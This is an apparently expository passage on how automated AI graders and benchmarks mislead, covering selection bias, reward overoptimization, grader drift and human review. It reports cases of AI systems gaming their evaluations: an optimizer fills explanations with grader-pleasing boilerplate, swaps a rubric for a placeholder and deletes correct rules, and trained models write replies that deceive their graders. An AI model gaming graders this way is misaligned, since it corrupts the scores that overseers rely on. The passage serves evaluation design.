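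Selecting the version with the best score can mislead even when every grade is correct. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. Each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of questions. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 questions not used for selection. The tasks, which included school mathematics and sorting questions by type, had known answers, so grader bias could not explain a gap between the two scores.

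With 16 questions in the selection set, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on the held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In the exploratory runs, the first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4–39% of new versions were better than the one they would replace. The program was therefore choosing among mostly harmful proposals, using a test too small to identify the better ones. Two existing prompt optimizers had the same problem. With 16 validation questions, reported gains were too high by up to 26 points for GEPA and 7 points for MIPROv2.

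Suppose the shop tests 20 changes in a day and none has a real effect, but each flips the grader's verdict on a random 10% of the 500 test conversations. The measured gain for each change then has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If the errors are independent, the best-scoring change will seem to add about 2.6 points. With only 16 conversations, it would seem to add about 15 points.

Hu and Tang tried several remedies. Stricter rules for accepting a change did no better over whole runs than keeping every change that scored higher. Drawing a new selection set each round did not raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it. A hidden test set of 64 questions that the program never used for selection worked better. Scoring the first and current instructions on it removed the bias from the reported gain, on average. But a single estimate was still off by about 6 points, so a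 hidden set of that size cannot confirm a gain of 2 or 3 points.

A team also has to avoid basing decisions on the hidden set. If it drops a variant for doing badly there and tries another, it has begun selecting on that set too.

### Choosing among replies

Some products generate several replies to a question and send the one the grader scores highest. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four replies to each. GPT-5 scored the replies from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but it picked the best reply only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

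Landesberg measured the benefit as a recovery rate:

recovery = (grader's pick − random pick) / (best possible pick − random pick)

Each term is the average reference score of the replies chosen that way. If four replies score 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick scores 0.74 on average, so a perfect grader would gain 0.16. GPT-5 recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain across the prompts.

As in comparisons between two systems, much of the 0.47 correlation came from differences between prompts rather than between replies. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, and it gave two replies to the same prompt equal scores about two-thirds of the time.

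Including easy comparisons in a validation set can hide this weakness. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad reply to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, though GPT-5 was no better at telling the similar replies apart. A team should therefore validate its grader on the kinds of replies the grader will have to choose between.

Asking GPT-5 to compare two replies directly raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 pairs, although 500 of these were easy pairs that included a bad reply. This improvement did not carry over reliably to sets of four replies. In a stricter test that compared every pair and counted the tokens, comparison did worse than scoring. Using a different grader can also help, as recovery on a 500-prompt sample ranged from 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2.

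These results apply less to a developer choosing between whole versions of an agent. Landesberg accepts that overall correlation can be suitable for comparing systems' averages over many prompts. The reference scores are also only a stand-in for true quality, and the study did not test repeated rounds of optimization.

### An optimizer that learns from the verdicts

A hidden test set corrects for luck with particular questions. But if the same model grades it, a variant that exploits the grader's weaknesses will probably do well on the hidden questions too.

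Wahi saw an optimizer exploit such a weakness in a system that checks contracts. The optimizer was a model that rewrote an agent's prompt to raise the agent's score. Part of that score came from a grader that compared the agent's explanations with human ones and gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer made the agent open every explanation with boilerplate full of those terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects.

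The optimizer also exploited faults outside the grader. In an early prototype, instead of improving a prompt for grading code, it replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program couldn't parse the grader's resulting output, so it entered a default score of 3 for everything. Those 3s happened to be closer to the human scores than the original grader's scores were, reducing the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the program selected the empty rubric. In another case, a data error had marked a contract without mandatory tax clauses as compliant, and the optimizer deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's prompt to match the label.

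This is still selection among variants, since nobody retrained a model, but the search is more directed than trying 100 prompts at random. A programmer who reads the grader's explanations and rewords the prompt until the failures disappear does much the same thing by hand.

Wahi's main defense is a set of mechanical rules that a favorable model verdict cannot override. They limit the size of each edit, check that the prompt still produces the required format, and reverse changes that lower the pass rate. Over about 50 rounds, these and the other fixed checks stopped or reversed 13 changes, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi does not report how many bad changes got through, so the share caught is unknown.

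The system also keeps a fixed set of test cases hidden from the optimizer. On the largest test suite, one round of optimization raised the score by 11.1 points on the 81 cases the optimizer could use and by 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones. The similar gains are encouraging, but 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two more passes. The other suites either had hidden sets of four to eight cases or were too small to have one.

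Another defense is a canary case, which no honest agent can pass because its reference answer is absurd. A perfect score suggests that the agent has seen the answers. Wahi got the idea from a badly written case that exposed agents copying from cached answer files. A canary would probably not have caught the boilerplate explanations, because writing them didn't require knowing the answers. Wahi reports no mechanical remedy for a grader that treats a minor defect as more serious than a major one.

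### Failures that read like successes

An agent can politely tell a customer that it has booked a flight when the booking failed, and an automated grader may pass the attempt. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) calls this error over-crediting and measures it by the false-pass rate, the share of failed attempts that the grader passes.

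Over-crediting does more damage when a team uses the score to choose between versions. Suppose version A of the shop's agent solves 70% of cases, and its failures are obvious enough that the grader passes only 10% of them. Version B solves 60%, but its failures are polished enough that the grader passes 40% of them. If the grader also passes every real success, A scores 73% and B scores 76%, so the shop deploys the worse version.

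Quinn and colleagues tried to reduce false passes by using real outcomes to write the rubric. They took attempts from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program checks the final state of a database. A model repeatedly rewrote the rubric to make a grader's verdicts match the program's results. They then froze the rubric and tested it on other tasks, where the grader saw only the transcripts.

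The false-pass rate was 0.115 with this rubric and 0.173 with a generic one. That is a reduction of a third, although the paper describes it as over-crediting "roughly half as often". The difference comes from three attempts, and overall agreement with the true outcomes did not differ significantly. On WebShop, a simulated shopping test, the new rubric ranked attempts slightly better, but the generic rubric's scores were slightly closer to the true ones. The study used one small model as both agent and grader. The results support using outcomes to write rubrics, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

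Checking outcomes directly is a stronger defense where the team can do it. A database check would count version B's failed refunds as failures no matter how well the replies read. During development, the team can run these checks on a simulated shop. With live customers, it can check the records afterwards but can't issue a trial refund just to grade the agent.

An outcome can also become a bad target. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of the cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. If the shop ranks its variants by the share of tickets they close, it may choose one that closes tickets before solving the problem.

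### Training on the score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a language model is optimized too far against an automated score. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people to supply the "true" score. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of the large model's comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, either by training it with the proxy's score as the reward or by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

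The true score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. For keeping the best of n answers, this curve fitted the results:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

The variable d measures how far optimization has moved the model's output from where it began, and α and β depend on the proxy. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. For training, the curve is d × (α − β × log d), which also rises and then falls.

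Picking the best of n answers moves the output slowly as n grows, because d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n). For 100 answers d is about 1.9, and for 60,000 it is only 3.2. Gao and colleagues proposed the curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Training can move the model much further, but it also needs a larger d to reach the same proxy score.

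If regressional Goodhart with normally distributed errors were the only problem, the true score would keep rising, as in the third column of the earlier table. Gao and colleagues think the fall in the true score comes mainly from extremal Goodhart, as the answers move outside the range the proxy was trained on.

Larger proxies and more training comparisons both reduced the damage, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the number of comparisons to the theory because the point where the true score starts to fall depends on it. A team that can afford only a few human labels therefore has less room to optimize. In the 2022 experiment, penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point worked much like stopping early. But the team needs to measure true quality, through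 human ratings or real outcomes, to know when to stop.

Some failures in training have little to do with model graders. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained a model on yes/no legal questions with a reward that counted only citations, legal jargon and length. The reward rose while accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072. Most of the drop came from missing answers, because the replies grew so long that they hit the length limit before the answer line. The share of replies with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. A one-line program would certainly detect a missing answer, and a model grader probably would too.

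### A second grader

The failures that graders miss are harder to catch with another grader. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the 2022 design, using GPT-OSS-120B as the true judge. They trained smaller graders to imitate its scores, then trained chat models against those graders. Only some of the graders reasoned before scoring.

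With the graders that gave an immediate score, the chat models' scores from the training grader rose while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell, as in earlier experiments. With the reasoning graders, the scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose too, but the researchers read the output and found that the chat models had learned to write replies that deceived the graders. The replies also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. As the grader on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, it gave one small trained model a win rate of about 90% against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

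Checking the graders on a fixed test set, as is usual, gave little warning of their effects in training. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of grader differed much less in how well they agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on that set, yet those effects were very different. GPT-OSS-120B's instructions also included a rule against manipulative replies, but it didn't prevent such replies.

Leaderboard results had already shown that different graders can share a weakness. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a program giving the same irrelevant answer to every question scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, and an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, even after a correction for answer length. Those graders are old, and an ordinary team wouldn't submit such an answer, but a company that wants to rank high on a public leaderboard has a reason to look for similar tricks.

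A panel of models may be harder to fool than a single grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks the training grader against GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and uses their unanimous verdicts only for evaluation. Each model scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1 against human graders in medicine and science, about as well as people match each other. The panel uses the same rubric as the training grader, so it can expose that grader's mistakes but not criteria missing from the rubric. Models also share many of their errors, as Li and colleagues found with their 32 models, so the three models' verdicts are not independent.

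*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead proposes changing the target during training. At each step, a program removes a random part of the rubric before scoring, so that the model can't rely on a fixed template that satisfies every line. This may prevent some tricks, but it doesn't add criteria that were missing from the original rubric.

### Human approval as a target

Gao and colleagues assume in their experiment that the true score is right. With real people, a model can also learn to win approval without doing the task. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, because the raters judged it by what they could see.

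People who rate text also have exploitable habits, such as the preference for longer answers that Dubois and colleagues measured. If a team replaced its model grader with people and then tested hundreds of variants against their ratings, it would still select partly for those habits. The selection pressure would be more limited because the same budget would cover fewer variants.

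## Measurements over time: when the test, the grader or the raters change

The optimization experiments compared variants tested at the same time. A team that runs continuous evaluation also compares this month's score with last month's, and that comparison can mislead even if nobody has tried to optimize for the grader. The score can change for at least five reasons.

| What changed | Observable sign |
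|---|---|
| The system | The old and new versions score differently on the same questions, with the same grader, in the same week |
| The grader | The scores of old, unchanged outputs move |
| The test items leaked or became too easy | Scores rise on the old test but not on newly written questions of the same kind, or nearly every system scores close to the maximum |
| The incoming cases | The mix of topics shifts, while scores within each topic and on a fixed test set hold steady |
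| The standard of "good" | People give old outputs different marks from the ones they gave before |

Most of these checks need saved material, such as the old version, outputs or human labels. A team that overwrites this material each month can see that the score moved but will struggle to find out why.

A change in the mix of incoming cases is easy to mistake for a fault in the system. Suppose the shop's agent gets a passing grade on 90% of delivery questions and 60% of refund questions. After a faulty batch of kettles, refund questions grow from 20% to 40% of the total. The overall score falls from 84% to 78%, although the agent handles both topics as well as before. Reporting each topic separately would show that neither score had changed.

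When new kinds of cases arrive, a fixed grader can also lose agreement with the intended human standard, as *PromptOps* (2026) describes. Only human labels on current traffic reveal this, as in the earlier example of the shop's more persuasive agent. The team can then revise the grading prompt, but *PromptOps* warns that a revision can fix known failures while breaking cases the grader used to handle well.

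### Anchor items

Anchor items are a fixed set of old outputs that the current grader scores again each period. The outputs never change, so a consistent change in their scores must come from the grader.

Suppose the shop's live score falls from 82 to 78 while the average on its anchor items falls from 80 to 77. If the grader became harsher by the same amount on both, that change accounts for about 3 of the 4 points. The remaining point could come from the agent, the customers' questions or chance.

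The grader may not have shifted equally on the anchors and the live replies, though. Suppose the grader began scoring refund replies 10 points lower and scored everything else as before. If refunds make up 30% of the anchors and 40% of live traffic, the anchor score falls by 3 points and the live score by 4, and the change in the grader accounts for all 4. The shop should therefore compare anchors and live replies topic by topic.

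A three-point fall may also be noise. With 200 anchors, a fall from 80% to 77% means six fewer passes. If, say, ten replies went from pass to fail and four went the other way, the margin of error would be about 3.6 points, more than the fall itself. Regrading all 200 anchors costs about $24 at the model price in the yearly bill, so the shop can afford to do it several times and average out the grader's inconsistency.

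Changing the grading model can have much larger effects. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared how two successive versions of Mistral-Small, an open-weight model, scored the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer version gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the top 30% changed. With so many ties, much of the new top 30% was probably arbitrary.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of successive model versions on essay scoring. How harshly the models graded changed in all five pairs, and their agreement with human raters clearly changed in four. The researchers had predicted the change in harshness but expected agreement to stay about the same. Agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell by more from 4.5 to 4.6, so a newer version is not reliably a better grader. The models ran on a hosted platform, so some of the change could have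 come from the software that served them.

### False alarms from constant checking

A weekly check means 52 tests a year. At the usual 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93

On average, the team would investigate 2.6 false alarms a year. Using a stricter significance level of about 0.1% for each test would bring the chance of at least one false alarm in a year back to 5%. But this works only if the team fixes the number of tests in advance, and a dashboard that updates after every reply has no fixed number.

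Some tests remain valid whenever the team checks the results and whenever it stops. One kind works like a series of bets. Suppose the grader normally fails 20% of anchors, and the team wants to know whether it has become harsher. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and has the grader mark randomly drawn anchors. Each failed anchor multiplies the stake by 1.4, and each passed one multiplies it by 0.9. If the grader hasn't changed, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the stake doesn't tend to grow. By a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the team checks.

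If the grader now fails 40% of anchors, the stake reaches 20 after about 42 gradings. If the failure rate instead rises from 20% to 23%, as in the shop's example, reaching 20 takes about 1,100 gradings, even with multipliers chosen for a rise of that size. Comparing each anchor's new mark with its earlier one removes some of the noise and reduces the number of gradings required.

### Was it the system or the grader?

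In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) used tests of this kind to decide whether a fall in scores came from the system or its grader. The method uses two monitors.

The first monitor tracks the system's quality. A cheap model grader scores every item in a stream, and a more expensive one scores a random 30%. The monitor combines their scores using a form of prediction-powered inference and raises an alarm if quality falls on any topic. It treats the expensive grader's scores as correct, so if that grader becomes harsher, the monitor can raise an alarm even though quality has not fallen.

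The second monitor checks the expensive grader for changes, using 200 anchor items that people labelled before the stream began. After every fifth live item, the expensive grader marks one anchor chosen at random, and the monitor bets on a change in the gap between that mark and the human label. The anchors and their labels are fixed, so a worse product cannot move this gap, and any lasting shift comes from the grader. The labels also reduce the noise and show whether the grader has moved closer to people's judgements or further away.

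A rule then combines the alarms. If only the first monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is "system". If the anchor monitor raises one first, or within a permitted delay after the other monitor does, the verdict is "judge", meaning the grader. Li calls this delay the guard window.

The experiments used 1,498 assistant replies and 1,498 summaries that people had already rated. Each run was a stream of 1,200 items with a change at item 300, and Li repeated each run 60 times with different random draws. The first grader change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The second kept the model but used a stricter prompt, which included an instruction to choose the lower score when undecided between two. The third lowered the scores artificially. The table covers runs in which only the grader changed.

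| Change to the grader | Largest average shift, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Correct verdicts, replies | Correct verdicts, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient model | +0.07 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, guard window of 300 items | −0.15 for replies, −0.23 for summaries | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Artificial shift, guard window of 50 items | −0.25 | 60 of 60 | 55 of 60 |

With the lenient model, the method never attributed the change to the system, and its ten errors were missed changes. It avoided false attributions partly because the first monitor responds only to falls in quality, so a more lenient grader could not have set it off, as Li acknowledges. The stricter prompt is a better test because it pushes the first monitor toward a false alarm. With a guard window of 50 items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 10 of the 60 reply runs, compared with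 3 at 300 items.

In another 60 reply runs, the product got worse at the same time as the grader's prompt became stricter. With the wider window, the method attributed the change to the grader in 53 of them. Li counts this as correct, because a changed grader makes the first alarm unreliable. But the team still has to recalibrate the grader and test the system again, because stopping there would leave a real fault in the product.

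When only the product got worse, the method detected the decline in 41 of 60 reply runs and 56 of 60 summary runs. It wrongly attributed the decline to the grader in two runs on each dataset and missed it in the rest.

A small anchor set can lead to a wrong diagnosis. With 50 anchors and one regrading every 20 items, the method wrongly attributed the artificial shift to the system in 48 of 60 reply runs and 58 of 60 summary runs. The first monitor raised its alarm roughly 300 items before the anchor monitor did. A team in that position would probably roll back a product that had not gotten worse.

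Li also tried what the paper calls the industry's default check, a rolling test at the 5% level after every new observation. The rolling test gave false alarms in 75% of the reply streams in which nothing changed and 67% of such summary streams, compared with 3% of each for the betting test. But the betting test took a median of 498 items to detect the lenient model on the reply data, while the rolling test took 130.

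Both tests track averages, which can hide changes in individual scores. On average, the lenient model scored correctness only 0.008 lower than the old model did, but it gave 30% of the replies a different score. A team that uses individual verdicts, for instance to block bad replies, should also count how many anchor verdicts have changed.

Scoring all 1,200 items with the expensive grader would cost $1.87 at Li's prices, and the two monitors would cost about a third less. The 200 human labels would cost $1,834 at the Rwandan clinicians' rate, but the team can reuse them for as long as they reflect what people want.

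### People become harder to please

The labels on anchor items can go out of date unnoticed. If people come to expect more while the grader stays the same, the grader becomes too lenient by current standards, but the gap between its marks and the old labels doesn't change. Only new human labels would show the problem.

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that visitors to Chatbot Arena became more likely to reject both answers they were shown. Visitors can choose an answer, declare a tie or vote that both answers are bad. The researchers examined 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models with fixed versions. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and on the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

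Fourteen pairs had enough votes both early and late for a direct comparison. The share rose in all of them, and overall it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

Chen and colleagues also calculated a separate trend for each of 18 fixed models with many votes. The trends averaged +1.40 points a month, and 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting worse. The researchers then estimated each month's change in voters' harshness from reference pairs that excluded the model being measured, and subtracted it. This reduced the average trend to +0.19 points a month.

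Voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so the change probably isn't only due to harsher people joining the site. People who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Harder questions don't seem to explain the change. Harshness still rose by 1.30 points a month on easy, single-question prompts in English, and adjusting for language, content and difficulty reduced the main estimate only from 1.71 to 1.63.

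The vote log contains no text, so the researchers couldn't check whether people judged identical answers differently. They identified voters by network address, which several people can share. They also couldn't tell whether voters raised their standards or noticed more flaws. The data end in August 2024, so the current rate of change is unknown.

Side-by-side choices were more stable. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of 2024 as at the start. A team that needs comparisons over a long period is therefore safer asking people to choose the better of two answers than asking them whether an answer is acceptable.

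Raw approval can hide progress for the same reason. An average model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

A model grader with fixed weights and a fixed prompt doesn't become stricter as better products appear, so it is useful for measuring progress against a constant standard. But the shop also needs to know whether today's customers are satisfied. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both a fixed-standard measure and a current one, since users' needs may really have risen.

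### Criteria that change during grading

People can also change their standard within a single grading session, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, 2024) calls "criteria drift". The paper presents EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and drafts several graders for them, as code or prompts. Users grade a sample of outputs, and the tool selects the drafts that best match their grades. Users needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen, so they could not have written a complete rubric beforehand.

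The human rater in the kettle example passed a stock apology because the rubric had no rule against it. After reading twenty such apologies, she might decide that they show no empathy and start failing them. Her first twenty grades and her later ones would then follow different standards, and a model grader tuned to the whole set would look inconsistent even though some of the inconsistency is hers.

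The shop can have the rater settle the rubric on a first batch and then regrade that batch. Regrading 100 replies would cost $917 at the clinicians' rate. When the shop changes the rubric later, it should grade one week's replies under both versions. If the old rubric gives 82 and the new one gives 74, the shop can mark an 8-point step on its chart so that nobody mistakes the drop for a decline in the agent.

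### The decay of SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can lose its value even when its grader never changes. In SWE-bench Verified, a model edits code to solve 500 problems from open-source software projects. Unit tests grade the result, so there is no grading model or prompt to drift.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. By early 2026, the best scores were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82.

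In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a working solution that gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For one problem, the description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three.

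The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. But those 82 problems are 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest score a model could get without it would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

The problems and their solutions are public, and some models had been trained on some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter during training from the software's release notes.

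The auditors then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems. All three could reproduce an original fix or exact details of a problem description for at least some tasks. A model that can reproduce the original fix can pass a flawed test that rejects other correct solutions, so a higher score may reflect memorization rather than better programming.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI competes with other companies on these tests, so it has an interest in which ones count. However, it published examples that outsiders can check, including answers its own model had memorized.

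The replacement didn't last long either. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation to use the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little to catch incomplete fixes.

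In this second audit, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks, AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. The model-assisted review found most of the faults, but the engineers were more than twice as likely to report tests that checked too little. The engineers did 1,430 individual reviews in total, maintenance work that a price per grade does not include.

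### Frozen tests and regenerated tests

A frozen test lets a team compare versions on the same questions. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used frozen questions to test whether scores for truthfulness, bias and safety carry over from one generation of a model to the next. The study covered three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on five benchmarks, with a program extracting the answers. Between generations, scores rose or fell by an average of 8.00 points, compared with about 2.2 expected from random error alone. Scores fell in 47.5% of cases. Qwen's truthfulness score rose from 42.5% to 51.3%, then fell to 24.7%.

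These results come from small open models, run in compressed form on 200 questions per benchmark. Four of the five benchmarks were non-standard versions. The average change could be quite different for large commercial models. Even so, a buyer shouldn't assume that the last generation's safety score applies to a new model with the same brand name.

Frozen questions become less useful as they leak or as developers tune their systems to them. New questions avoid that problem, but they may differ in difficulty, and even new wording can change a score. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded mathematics and general-knowledge problems in about 20 ways each, trying to keep the meaning and answer the same. Across eight open models, the gap between a model's best and worst case averaged 74.7 points. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on a set of school mathematics problems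 in their original wording, 38.2% in the worst case and 99.2% in the best.

The definitions make that gap look alarming. The worst-case score counts a problem as correct only if the model gets the original and every rewording right, while the best-case score requires just one right answer. If a model had an independent 5% chance of error on each of 21 wordings, its worst-case score would be 34% and its best-case score almost 100%, although its average score on any one wording would be 95%.

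However, some individual kinds of rewording had large effects. The models lost 48.9% of their correct answers when problems were split into a series of smaller questions, and 11.7% when only whitespace was added. When the original score was above 60%, rewording always made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct, partly because a strong model has few wrong answers left to correct.

Some of the apparent errors in these figures may come from faulty rewordings, because models judged whether each rewording kept the same answer and no person checked their decisions. All the problems also had definite answers, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a model-graded test of open-ended replies.

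A team that writes new tests every month may see its score change because the questions are different. Bloom has this problem because it generates new scenarios on each run. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask users to cite the configuration with every score, and they offer fixed prompts for exact comparisons.

The shop can reduce the problem by running both tests during a changeover. Suppose the same version of its agent scores 82 on the old test and 76 on the new one. If the next version scores 79 on the new test, it has probably improved by 3 points, but a chart that ignored the changeover would show a 3-point decline. Some of the 6-point gap may be because programmers had tuned the agent to the old questions, in which case the earlier scores were too high.

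Each changeover adds uncertainty. If the measured gap between two tests has a margin of error of 2 points, a comparison across four changeovers has a margin of 4 points from the changeovers alone. For long-term comparisons, the shop could also keep a small private set of questions that it never replaces and runs only a few times a year. Fewer people would have a chance to tune the agent to them, but the questions would still go out of date as the shop's products and policies changed.

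## Reports from organisations: what people still check and what was missed

Hidden test sets, anchor items and fresh calibration labels all rely on people still reading some of their systems' output. Surveys suggest that most teams do, but the surveys record whether a team uses a method, not how many transcripts it reads. A team whose engineer glances at ten replies before a release can give the same answer as a company that employs six clinicians to read transcripts.

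### What teams say they check

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked people who build AI agents which methods gave them confidence in the output. Among those with an agent in production or on trial, 74% named human checks, 52% named models and 42% named fixed rules. The survey drew 306 responses between July and October 2025, 86 of them about such agents, but this question was in an optional second part and only 31 of the 86 answered it. The percentages therefore represent 23, 16 and 13 answers, with 95% intervals of about 57% to 86% for human checks and 35% to 68% for models.

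The categories were also broad. "Human" checks included users looking up citations, and "model" checks included having a system answer several times and comparing the answers, which involves no grader. Respondents could tick more than one method, so their answers don't support the abstract's claim that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation". Pan and colleagues warn against reading their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google and IBM, supported the research with gifts.

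Few of these teams had replaced people altogether. The paper reports that 39% combined models with human checks, which works out to 12 of the 16 that used models.

Two larger surveys came from companies with an interest in the market. LangChain, which sells evaluation software, received 1,340 responses in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) presented a survey of 1,048 people by the investment firm Amplify and the software companies Notion and Vercel. About 68% of those respondents worked at organisations with fewer than 100 people. Yaron is a partner at Amplify and invests in companies that serve AI engineers.

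| Survey | Period | Human checks | Model graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | July–October 2025 | 74% | 52%, including other model-based checks |
| LangChain | November–December 2025 | 59.8% | 53.3% |
| Yaron | May–June 2026 | 61%, "manual review / vibe checks" | 41% |

The surveys had different respondents and questions, so the last column doesn't show that organisations are using model graders less. LangChain's two figures also appear to exclude the 29.5% of its respondents who do no evaluation. If so, about 38% of all its respondents used model graders, close to Yaron's 41%. Yaron's percentages aren't all based on the same number of people either, according to Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI*, a write-up of the same survey.

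The 61% figure is a generous measure of human evaluation because it counts "vibe checks", which are informal looks at some outputs. Another 11% of respondents had no formal process at all. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate AI products, found a similar mix. The practitioners wanted automated evaluation that scales, but relied heavily on developers' intuition, user feedback and expert assessments.

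Pan and colleagues' interviews with 20 teams show in more detail what the human checks involve. During development, experts help write test cases and review answers. Other checks are part of the product, such as an engineer approving an agent's suggested repair before anyone carries it out. Fifteen of the teams had no set of test tasks with expected answers. Some also had no quick way to find out whether their agent was right. Mistakes by an AI agent that handles insurance, for instance, might be discovered only through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval.

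Every interviewed team that used model graders also used human reviewers. The grader gave each response a confidence score, and experts checked the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The team can find the grader's high-confidence errors only by checking that random sample.

### How much a person can read

Suppose the shop has 10,000 transcripts from its agent, and ten of them contain a serious fault. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take 1,667 hours, or about 42 full-time weeks, and would cost $100,000 at $60 an hour.

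If the shop reads a random share f of the transcripts, and b of them are bad, the chance of missing every bad one is about:

(1 − f)^b

With a 1% sample and ten bad transcripts, that is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%.

| Share read | Hours | Chance of finding at least one of 10 bad transcripts | Chance of finding at least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 83 | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 167 | 65% | Over 99.9% |
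| 26% | 433 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that the reader recognizes every fault on sight, but a tired reader may miss some. Even if 100 random transcripts contain no fault, the true rate could be as high as 3%, or 300 of the 10,000.

A grader can point human reviewers to the transcripts most likely to contain serious faults. Suppose six of the ten bad transcripts have a fault that the rubric covers and four have one that it doesn't. The grader flags 200 transcripts, including all six with the covered fault. A reviewer who reads those 200 finds the six serious faults in 33 hours. Spending the same time on randomly chosen transcripts would give an 18% chance of finding any of the ten.

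But reading flagged transcripts won't reveal the other four, because they are among the 9,800 that the grader passed. A random sample of 100 passed transcripts has only a 4% chance of including at least one of them. For a 50% chance, the shop would have to read about 1,560, which would take 260 hours.

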